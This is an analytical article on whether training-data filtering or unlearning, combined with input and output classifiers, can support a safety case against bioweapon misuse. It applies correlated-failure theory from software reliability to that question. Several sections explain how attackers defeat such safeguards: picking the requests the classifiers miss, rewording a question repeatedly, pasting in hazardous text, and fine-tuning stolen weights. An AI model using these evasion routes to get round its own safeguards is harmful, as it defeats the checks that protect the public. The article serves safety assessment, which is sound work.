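# Combining knowledge removal and classifier gates in arguments that an AI model is safe from misuse

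## Knowledge removal, classifier gates and the argument for using both

Large language models are trained on large amounts of text, some of which could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers have two ways to keep a model from passing on such help. Knowledge removal leaves the model without the hazardous knowledge. A classifier gate adds a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous, while the original model stays unchanged. A developer can use either or both.

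Suppose a developer has used both methods. Before training, it deleted papers and web pages that bear on biological weapons. It now offers the model as an online service, with one classifier checking what users type and another checking what the model writes back. A regulator asks how likely it is that the service will help somebody carry out an attack. The developer knows that its filter missed some documents and that testers have got past its classifiers, so naming the two safeguards is not enough. It needs to give an estimate, or at least an upper limit, and a reason to believe it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. He adds that such risks never reach zero but can become very small.

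### How each layer works, and when it fails

Data filtering deletes hazardous documents before training, so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) described an unusually detailed method in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents on biology close to weapons work. A blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, puts the number of terms at about 6,000. A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two hits, roughly 92 percent of the main training set, were kept without further checks. A small classifier scored the rest and removed those above a set threshold. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more hits.

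According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers who filter training data must either keep some dangerous text or lose some useful text. This is partly because unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on data cleaning. Filtering at realistic scale is therefore incomplete. Most leading laboratories do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned it said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

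Unlearning starts later, from a model that already has the knowledge, and uses further training to erase or suppress it. One method, circuit breaking, works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Trainers penalise any change in the activations on a set of harmless text. On a set of hazardous text, they push the activations until they are at right angles to their original values, which should disrupt whatever the model would have done with the material. The knowledge may survive this training. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting older research, which suggests that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen body of text) typically puts a thin wrapper over a capability and leaves the capability intact. Residual knowledge is hazardous knowledge that a model still has, or can reconstruct, after removal.

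Some newer methods fall between filtering and unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model on filtered text but insert steps that make it worse at predicting the unwanted material. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes steering the unwanted knowledge into one part of the model's parameters and then deleting that part. Both methods count as knowledge removal because they change what the model knows.

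A classifier gate works on the traffic. In the design that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through, an input classifier checks every request, rejects the ones it judges harmful and logs the incident. If a request gets past, the model writes an answer, and an output classifier looks at request and answer together before the user sees anything. The check on the answer matters because an innocent-sounding question can draw out dangerous material. Behind the gate the model still knows everything it knew before. Gates also err in the other direction and turn away students and vaccine researchers, which limits how strict a developer can afford to make them. (Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline, belongs with neither layer: it changes what the model is willing to say and leaves the knowledge where it was.)

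Each layer's failure rate is the share of hazardous requests on which it fails to prevent a useful answer. Removal fails on a request when the model's answer is useful. A document that gets past the data filter does not count as a failure by itself, and neither does a fluent but useless answer. A gate fails when it lets both the request and the answer through.

Usefulness comes in degrees, unlike a gate's failure, which either happens or doesn't. Clymer and colleagues grade answers from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 1 (as helpful as the same model with its safeguards off), so somebody has to decide what score counts as useful. The usual tests of removal don't measure usefulness directly. WMDP-Bio, the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, consists of four-way multiple-choice questions about the biology surrounding weapons work. A model might score badly on it and still help somebody through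 one difficult step, or score well and be no use in a laboratory.

### Four outcomes, one of them harmful

With both layers in place, every hazardous request ends in one of four ways.

| | Gate blocks the request or the answer | Gate admits both |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge absent** | The user gets nothing, and the model had nothing useful to give | The user gets an answer of no use |
| **Knowledge present** | The model could have helped, but the help never arrives | **Joint failure: the user gets a useful answer** |

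Harm requires a joint failure, shown in the bottom right-hand cell, in which the gate admits a hazardous request and the model answers it usefully. The developer in the example is being asked how often this happens, but has information only about the rows and columns separately. If the layers fail independently, the rate of joint failure is the product of their individual failure rates, but nothing in the table guarantees that they do.

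"Knowledge present" has to cover both what the model learned in training and supplied context, meaning hazardous text that reaches the model during use, from the user or from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed with their filtered models that a model can use such text even if it never learned the subject in training. Each cell describes a single request. A person working towards a weapon would send many, so a joint failure that is rare per request may not be rare for somebody persistent. However, a person who gets a useful answer would still have much more to do before they could carry out an attack.

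The table also supports using both layers, because each covers a gap in the other. Safety engineers call this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. O'Brien and colleagues argue that input classifiers reduce the number of successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. EleutherAI adds that even a fully jailbroken model (one whose user has bypassed every restriction) is unlikely to be much help if it lacks knowledge of the subject. A gate can catch a hazardous paper that a user pastes into the conversation, which filtering the training data cannot do. O'Brien and colleagues also see a practical benefit for companies, which could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only, so that legitimate researchers lose less.

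Developers have adopted the term, as in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which puts the company's safeguards under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires "multiple layers of independent safeguards". A developer who uses the term in that sense is claiming that its safeguards are independent, and still needs to show that they are.

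### What a developer can claim

To answer the regulator properly, a developer would write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" but says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

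A safety case about misuse centers on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. An uplift study measures this by comparing how people do on a task with and without the model. Clymer and colleagues apply the same idea to society as a whole. They estimate the risk when the safeguarded assistant is available and subtract the risk that would exist without it. Their hypothetical developer must then show that the assistant does not push risk above a threshold.

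There are two familiar ways to argue that a model is safe from misuse. An inability claim is that the model cannot give meaningful help with a harm, even if it tries. A safeguard claim is that the model could help but something prevents it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives sample wordings for both. In the inability version, the system is not capable of serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used". The safeguard version needs two further premises: that nobody will modify the system to unlock the capability, and that nobody will steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

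The inability claim is the better one to have because it depends on few assumptions, but it is getting harder to make. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that several developers had released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical assistant that gives meaningful uplift without safeguards, and they note that its developer therefore cannot make an inability case.

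Partial removal sits awkwardly with both claims. A partly filtered model still answers some hazardous requests usefully, so its developer cannot truthfully call it unable to help. Even complete removal would not quite earn the words "regardless of how it is used", because users can supply the missing text themselves. (That gap may be smaller than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, the person could have used the search tool directly, and the model adds little.)

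The safeguard claim fits badly for a different reason. It assumes a dangerous model and concerns how hard the dangerous answers are to reach, whereas removal makes the answers themselves less useful. This complicates grading. On the scale that Clymer and colleagues use, the top mark goes to an answer as good as the one from the model before any safeguards. For a filtered model, that baseline could be the same model with the gate switched off, or an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. With the first baseline, a mediocre answer can earn full marks, and the developer has to credit the removal elsewhere in the argument. The second requires training another model. O'Brien and colleagues did so with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. For a frontier model, it would mean paying for a very expensive training run a second time.

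### Hosted models, downloaded models and stolen ones

The discussion so far has assumed a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which users reach only through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through the gate. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that many standard protocols assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Once the weights are released, whoever holds a copy has those powers over it. A company that runs the model for its own customers may well install a gate, but an attacker can use a copy without one.

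Bengio and colleagues also stress that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. Theft could leave a developer in much the same position, and the thief would face none of the commercial or legal pressures that make a company keep its safeguards on. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they doubted that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers.

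Removal, by contrast, is built into the weights, so it is still there when a model is downloaded or stolen. For such a model, the "blocks" column of the table is empty, every request counts as admitted, and the joint failure rate is just the failure rate of removal. That rate can rise, because whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the model on hazardous text and teach it what the developer left out. Removal therefore makes a downloaded model harder to misuse, but can't be relied on to prevent misuse. In an intermediate arrangement, a company hosts the model but lets customers fine-tune it, so the gate can stay in place while the model's knowledge changes.

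This gives removal a second use even for a developer that never intends to publish its weights. The safeguard claim depends on nobody stealing them. If someone does, removal is the only one of the two layers that still works.

### What remains to be shown

The developer in the example has three questions to settle before it can give the regulator a figure.

A safety case needs a single estimate of risk, but the developer's evidence about knowledge removal and classifier gates is in different units. The evidence about removal consists of the model's exam scores and some degree of confidence that the knowledge is absent. The evidence about the gate is either the number of attacks that got through or the hours testers needed to find one that did.

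The layers may not fail independently. They could have a common cause, one fact or action that makes both fail. Suppose the developer used one list of dangerous topics to build both the filter and the classifiers. If a topic were missing from the list, the model would still contain knowledge of it and the classifiers would miss it. The layers can also affect each other directly. An output classifier judges whatever the model writes, and a filtered model writes different answers, so a failure rate that testers measured on an unfiltered model may not apply to the filtered one.

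Partial knowledge removal and an imperfect classifier gate might together justify a much lower estimate of risk than either would alone, even though neither makes the model unable to help with misuse. But removal might do little on the requests that the gate misses, in which case using both would give little more protection than the gate alone.

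## What two failure rates imply when the failures are correlated

Suppose the developer runs a large set of hazardous requests through its service. With the gate switched off, the filtered model gives a useful answer to 20 percent of them. The gate reads both the requests and the filtered model's answers, and lets 5 percent of the requests through. Both figures are invented to show how much can be inferred about joint failure from two failure rates.

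If the two failures were independent, their rates of 20 percent and 5 percent would multiply to 1 percent, so about one hazardous request in a hundred would get a useful answer. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) do the same calculation with illustrative figures in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The model refuses 60 percent of attacks, an input classifier stops 70 percent and an output classifier stops 50 percent, so multiplying the three miss rates leaves 6 percent of attacks getting through. They consider this a good starting point, but warn that the result is wrong if, for instance, the layers come from the same family of models and the same input fools all of them.

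Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, which here means that the gate is equally likely to admit a request whether or not the model can answer it. If it isn't, the developer needs a third number, such as the rate at which the gate admits requests the model can answer.

### The correlation and its limits

Score each layer 1 on a request if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Removal's failure rate, p₁, is the average of its scores, and the gate's, p₂, is the average of its own. Multiply the two scores for each request and the result is 1 only when both layers fail, so the average of those products is the joint failure rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from it gives the covariance of the scores. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no score are √(p(1 − p)), gives the failure correlation, ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

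**joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )**

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to stacks of AI safeguards. The formula is exact for any two layers that face the same requests. The first term is the joint failure rate if the layers fail independently, and the second corrects for correlation. In the example, the square root is 0.087, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2.6 percentage points, raising the joint failure rate from 1 percent to about 3.6 percent.

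A developer that doesn't know ρ can still put limits on the joint failure rate. Every joint failure is also a failure of the gate, so joint failures can't exceed 5 percent of requests. In general, the joint rate is at most the smaller of the two rates. It is also at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, as it is in the example. This lower limit matters only for very poor layers. If one fails on 70 percent of requests and the other on 60 percent, they must fail together on at least 30 percent.

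| Failure correlation (ρ) | Joint failure rate | Share of the gate's misses that removal makes harmless |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 (independence) | 1% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% |
| 0.46 (highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the model can answer every request that the gate admits, so knowledge removal makes the service no safer on these requests than an unfiltered model behind an equally good gate.

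The highest possible correlation here is 0.46. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, two layers can reach a correlation of 1 only if their failure rates are equal, because they would have to fail on exactly the same requests. A correlation that would normally look moderate can therefore mean that one layer adds no protection. Anyone reporting ρ for a pair of safeguards should also report both failure rates.

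### Why layers built separately fail together

Layers can fail together even without a common cause such as a shared list of topics. The explanation comes from software research in the 1980s, when engineers wanted programs reliable enough for aircraft and nuclear plants. One proposal, dating from 1978, was N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output. (According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.) Its supporters expected independent teams to produce programs that failed independently.

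Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined a large population of programmers and gave each input a difficulty, meaning the proportion of their programs that would fail on it. Take two programs at random from this population. On any particular input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaging this over all inputs gives:

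**chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty**

Independence predicts the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so two programs from this population will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, no matter how carefully the teams avoid contact. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26 percent of tosses instead of 25. If one coin lands tails, the 60 percent condition is more likely to be the one in effect, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

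The gap is small for coins but can be very large when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through a case with five possible inputs, in which a typical program fails 0.58 percent of the time. Squaring that suggests two programs would fail together about 0.003 percent of the time, but the true rate is 0.37 percent, roughly 110 times higher. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an engineer who assumed independence would think five programs were enough to bring the chance of failure below one in a billion, when it would take seventeen.

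Knowledge removal and a gate are less alike than two programs written to one specification, and what is hard for one might be easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions built by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. Covariance can be negative, so in theory the layers could fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify assuming this in a real application, although they think two different methods will generally beat two uses of the same one.

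The failures of knowledge removal and the classifier gate could be negatively or positively correlated. A blunt request for something that standard textbooks cover would probably get past removal, because the filter had to leave the textbooks in, but the gate should catch it. A question about an ordinary laboratory technique with a dangerous second use could get past both, because the filter may classify the relevant documents as harmless and the gate may do the same with the question.

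If the second kind of request is common enough, the example might split as follows, where "hardest" means hardest for the safeguards to stop.

| | Share of requests | Removal fails | Gate fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest requests | 10% | 80% | 41% | 32.8% |
| All others | 90% | 13.3% | 1% | 0.13% |
| Overall | 100% | 20% | 5% | 3.4% |

Within each group the layers are independent, so the last column is the product of the two before it. The overall failure rates are still 20 and 5 percent, but the joint rate is 3.4 percent, more than three times the 1 percent that multiplying the overall rates gives. Almost all of the joint failures come from the hardest tenth of requests. A developer that tested the layers separately and compared only the overall rates would not detect the higher joint rate.

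### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, reports the classic test of independence. Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished, and each got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

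Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked 241 results per case against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

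The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain them. Some of the faults came from ordinary gaps in understanding. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In a questionnaire, the students gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

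The counts for individual pairs show how widely the correlation can vary. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 cases and one Irvine program on 936. Independence predicts about two failures in common, but there were 325. The formula gives this pair a correlation of only 0.22, even though the joint rate is about 150 times the product of the two failure rates. Another Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and the same Irvine program failed on all of them. Their correlation was about 0.59, the upper limit for that pair, and using the Irvine program as a backup would not have helped. A different pair failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that independence predicts.

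The programmers were students, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. The experiment is a weaker case against backup programs than people often claim. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that when Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably worse than some single programs.

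So an average over many pairs doesn't show how often any one pair fails together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn that two components that each fail once in a thousand uses do not justify a claim of one failure in a million, though they derive a product bound for the special case in which one component may be free of faults. Otherwise, somebody has to measure how often the particular pair fails together. By the standard calculation in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review, 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a thousand requires about 4,600 tests without failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that aviation requires.

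An AI developer can afford to run a few thousand test requests. Choosing them is harder, because the result is reliable only to the extent that the requests resemble what users will send.

### When an attacker chooses the requests

Every rate so far is an average over some mix of requests. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. That is reasonable for a reactor, where dangerous conditions arise independently of the protection system's weak points. But an adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the safeguards and looks for their weak points.

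An attacker who has worked out which requests belong to the hardest tenth in the example could send only those. Removal would then fail 80 percent of the time and the gate 41 percent, so the joint failure rate would rise from 3.4 percent to 32.8 percent. The correlation would fall to zero, because the layers are independent within that group. The formula remains exact, but its inputs have changed, which raises the upper limit on the joint failure rate from 5 percent to 41 percent. A low correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the joint failure rate is low. A developer could truthfully report that its layers fail independently on the requests attackers actually send, even if the service answers about a third of them.

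An attacker can also raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the other tries, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the two safeguards fail independently, q is 1 percent, and the chance is about 10 percent over ten tries and 63 percent over a hundred. If their failures are correlated and q is 32.8 percent, the chance is about 98 percent over ten tries.

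Real attempts, however, are not independent. Someone who rewords a question a hundred times gets a hundred chances to get past the gate, but rewording does little to change whether the model has the knowledge to answer. Suppose, as a pessimistic simplification, that the gate has a separate 5 percent chance of failing at each new wording. The probability that it fails at least once in a hundred wordings is then 99 percent. If the model can still answer 20 percent of the questions, the attacker gets useful answers to nearly all of those. Counted per question instead of per request, the combined failure rate rises from 1 percent to almost 20 percent, the rate for removal alone. The gate could do much better if it caught some questions however the attacker phrased them, or if the developer noticed the blocked attempts and closed the account.

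The phrase "the same request" is also ambiguous. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who measured failure correlations between AI safeguards, distinguish three things a tester might record. The first is whether an attacker who writes a separate prompt for each safeguard can reach the same harmful topics past each one. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the very same prompt, and the formula describes only this measurement. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system, and they argue that neither of the first two sets a limit on it. An attacker who can beat each safeguard separately may still struggle to beat both at once, because a prompt that gets past one may be exactly the kind the other catches. But safeguards that run in sequence can change what the later ones receive, and testing each alone would not reveal the effect.

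### When the second layer is still worth having

A positive correlation between failures reduces the benefit of a second layer but usually does not eliminate it. Adding removal behind the gate lowers the combined failure rate by the gate's failure rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the model cannot answer usefully. At a correlation of 0.3, removal prevents 28 percent of the harmful answers that the gate alone would allow, compared with 80 percent under independence. That is still a useful reduction, but a disappointing gain from an expensive layer.

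If a filtered model answers 20 percent of hazardous requests and the gate misses 5 percent, adding the gate lowers the joint failure rate to 5 percent or less, whatever the correlation. Removal could be redundant because it has the higher failure rate. On a fixed set of requests, then, the two rates are enough to show that the gate helps, but showing that removal helps takes further evidence.

Software experiments suggest that such proof is often possible. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe an industrial-style experiment in which a second version masked about 70 percent of the failures of the first. Even in the strongly correlated pair of programs that failed together 325 times, each program was right in most of the cases where the other failed. The Virginia program, for example, was right in 65 percent of the cases where the Irvine program failed.

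A second layer also helps when the developer has underestimated how often the first one fails. A gate estimated to fail on 5 percent of requests may in fact fail on many more. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give a hypothetical case in which adding a second version halves the average failure rate, but makes the rate an assessor could certify with 99 percent confidence ten times lower. This would happen if good versions tended to share the same few faults while the extra faults in bad versions were scattered. A second layer may therefore strengthen a safety case more than the drop in the average failure rate suggests.

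The alternative to removal is to spend the money on a better gate. In the example, with a correlation of 0.3, cutting the gate's failure rate from 5 to 3.6 percent would do as much as removal on the test requests, though it might mean turning away more legitimate users. Removal helps more against someone who keeps rewording a question. On the same pessimistic assumption as before, an attacker who tried a hundred wordings would get at least one past the improved gate 97 percent of the time, and would reach a model with all its knowledge. With the original gate and the filtered model, the same attacker would get useful answers to about 20 percent of questions.

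## Combining confidence that knowledge is absent with a gate's failure rate

Multiplying two layers' failure rates can badly understate how often both fail together if their failures are correlated. Multiplying one layer's failure rate by the probability that the other layer can fail at all remains valid whatever the correlation. Littlewood and Rushby proved this for safety systems with two channels, meaning two components that can each prevent an accident on their own. A developer can use this result because evidence about removal often amounts to some degree of confidence that the knowledge is gone, while evidence about a gate can yield a failure rate.

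### A reactor with two ways to shut down

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection system one of the two authors helped assess in the early 1990s. Either of two systems can shut the reactor down in an emergency. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail in at most one emergency in a thousand. The secondary system does much less and doesn't rely on software, so it might be simple enough to have no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that as certain, but might accept it as probable.

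Littlewood and Rushby call the simple channel "possibly perfect". In their sense, a perfect channel would never fail through a design fault, however many emergencies it faced. Let pA be the complex channel's failure rate and pB the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The chance that the whole system fails in a randomly chosen emergency is then at most pA × pB. The proof is short:

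1. The system fails only if both channels fail in the same emergency. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the simple channel is imperfect, which has probability pB.
2. If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does. The system then fails as often as the complex channel.
3. The complex channel fails in a share pA of emergencies, whether or not the simple channel is perfect. A design fault in the simple channel is a fixed fact about how somebody built it, and knowing about it would not help anyone predict whether the complex channel will cope with the next emergency.
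4. The chance of system failure is therefore at most pA × pB.

Correlation between the failures cannot invalidate this bound, because step 2 already assumes the most damaging correlation possible. Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, which make separately written programs fail together, could defeat both channels, but only if the simple channel is imperfect, and the calculation already assumes that an imperfect simple channel provides no protection. Step 3 of the proof does need one kind of independence, between one channel's failure in a single emergency and a permanent property of the other channel.

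That property must be perfection itself. Littlewood and Rushby point out that "has a valid proof of correctness" could not replace it, because a channel could match a flawed specification exactly and still fail.

### Putting removal in the simple channel's place

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, so using their proof for a language model means extending it. The gate takes the place of the complex channel, and removal takes the place of the possibly perfect one. Removal counts as perfect if the model cannot give a useful answer to any hazardous request. Suppose, as before, that the gate lets through 5 percent of hazardous requests, and that an assessor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that removal left something useful behind. Then pA is 0.05, pB is 0.3, and the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen hazardous request is at most 0.015.

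pB is the probability that removal is imperfect, which is different from removal's failure rate. In the earlier example, the filtered model usefully answered 20 percent of hazardous requests. Even one useful answer shows that removal is imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound rises to 5 percent, the same as for the gate alone. Littlewood and Rushby apply the same standard to their simple channel. A single failure in final testing refutes the claim that the channel is perfect, and the engineers must replace all of it. Since removal is usually partial in practice, it will often not lower the bound.

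Perfection is also a demanding standard, even for a model with no known failures. It has to hold for every phrasing, in every language, at any point in a long conversation, and with any context the user supplies. A filtered model can use a hazardous paper that somebody pastes in. A developer could narrow the claim by counting an answer as useful only if it adds something to the supplied text, but explaining a difficult paper, or working out why a procedure in it went wrong, would still count.

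The developer could instead treat requests with supplied text separately and set pB to 1 for them. If these made up a tenth of hazardous requests, and the gate missed 5 percent of both kinds, the overall bound would be 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.85 percent. An attacker who knew about the gap would always supply the text, so the bound for that attacker's requests would be 5 percent.

Adaptive attackers can raise pA by choosing requests that the gate misses. In the worst case pA rises to 1 and the bound becomes pB, or 30 percent. pB does not rise, because perfection covers every request that an attacker might choose. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, note the related fact that a system's chance of running without failure for any length of time is at least its chance of being perfect.

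The 1.5 percent chance of success on each try is an average over two possibilities. There is a 70 percent chance that removal is complete and no request will ever succeed, and a 30 percent chance that up to 5 percent of requests will. A persistent attacker's overall chance of success therefore stays below 30 percent, however many times they try. If each try instead had an independent 1.5 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

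One weakness in the comparison with a reactor is that Sizewell's channels are separate, whereas an output classifier's failure rate may depend on whether removal worked. The proof needs the gate's failure rate when removal has not worked, so a developer that measured the gate around a model with no hazardous knowledge might get the wrong figure. To avoid this, the developer could count only the input classifier, which judges a request before the model answers. It could also test the gate around an unfiltered copy of the model, although a model with patchy knowledge might write answers that are harder to recognise as hazardous than the copy's.

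The other weak point is complexity. At Sizewell, the candidate for perfection was the simpler system, and engineers could hope to check all of it. Removal is a property of a neural network with billions of parameters, which is far more complex. Looking for a perfect gate instead would not help much. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, in 1997, on which a monitor treated any reading of a roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays during the emergency. The monitor worked as designed, but its rule was wrong. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the accuracy of such a rule varies from case to case, so engineers should measure how reliable it is instead of asking whether it is perfect. A gate's rule for what counts as hazardous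 is open to the same objection.

### When removal is nearly complete

Zhao and colleagues relaxed the requirement. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is no more than some small number, ε, chosen in advance. If pB now stands for the probability that removal is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

**chance of joint failure ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB**

The second term comes from the earlier proof and covers the case in which removal falls short of the standard. In the other case, which has probability 1 − pB, removal fails on at most a share ε of requests, so joint failures can't exceed that share. The gate doesn't lower the bound in this case, because it might also miss every request on which removal fails. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

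With pA at 0.05 and pB at 0.3, an ε of 0.1 percent raises the bound from 1.5 to 1.57 percent, and an ε of 1 percent raises it to 2.2 percent. At an ε of 5 percent the bound is also 5 percent, no better than the gate alone. The formula improves on the gate only if ε is smaller than the gate's failure rate. The filtered model that answers 20 percent of hazardous requests falls far short of that condition when the gate misses only 5 percent.

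How small ε should be depends on the claim. For a reactor, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε small enough that a quasi-perfect channel would probably never fail in its working life. If the reactor has about two emergencies a year for 50 years, an ε of one in ten thousand gives a 99 percent chance of no failures. An AI service that received 10,000 hazardous requests would need an ε of about one in a million for the same chance.

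Testing alone can rarely support a number this small. Zhao and colleagues gave an example loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, six of which never failed. The assessor in the example starts out fairly sure that the channel has at least a 22 percent chance of being perfect. The table gives upper limits, at 90 percent confidence, on the probability that the channel is not perfect after a run of tests without failure.

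| Tests without failure | Not quasi-perfect (ε of one in a million) | Not perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 100,000 | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 76.0% |

The last column barely changes because a channel with a tiny but non-zero failure rate would pass the same tests as a perfect one. Tests can support quasi-perfection, but in this example they add little support until their number exceeds 1/ε. Zhao and colleagues also assume, as Eckhardt and Lee did, that demands come at random from a fixed mix, so the result does not cover an adaptive attacker.

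A larger ε is easier to test for. If the model gave no useful answer to about 4,600 representative requests, that would support an ε of one in a thousand at 99 percent confidence. If the developer then set pB to 0.01, the bound would fall to about 0.15 percent. But the developer would need several thousand hazardous requests and experts to grade the answers, and none of the answers could be useful.

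Filtering training data on a narrow topic seems most likely to meet that standard, particularly if the topic depends on a few rare documents that a model could not reconstruct from general science. Filtering biology as a whole is less promising, because a filter that keeps useful text leaves a capable model plenty to reason from. With unlearning, the developer also starts with a model known to have the knowledge, and must show that no phrasing of a prompt will bring it back.

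### Doubts that affect both numbers

The bounds so far treat pA and pB as known, but an assessor has only estimates of them. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. Nobody can predict the toss of a coin they know is fair, however much they study it, but more tosses will reduce uncertainty over whether the coin is fair. The proof deals only with the first kind of uncertainty. An assessor's doubts about pA and pB are of the second kind, and doubt about one may well be linked to doubt about the other.

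Suppose the developer built both its filter and its gate from one threat model (its account of who might attack and what help they would need). The assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the threat model is badly wrong. If it is, the filter has certainly missed something and the gate performs much worse.

| | Probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model right | 90% | 2% | 22.2% | 0.44% |
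| Threat model wrong | 10% | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Average | | 5% | 30% | 3.6% |

The averages are still 5 and 30 percent, and multiplying them still gives 1.5 percent. But the average of the products is 3.6 percent, more than twice as high, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the threat model is wrong. The proof still holds within each row. The error comes from multiplying the two averages when a wrong threat model would raise both numbers.

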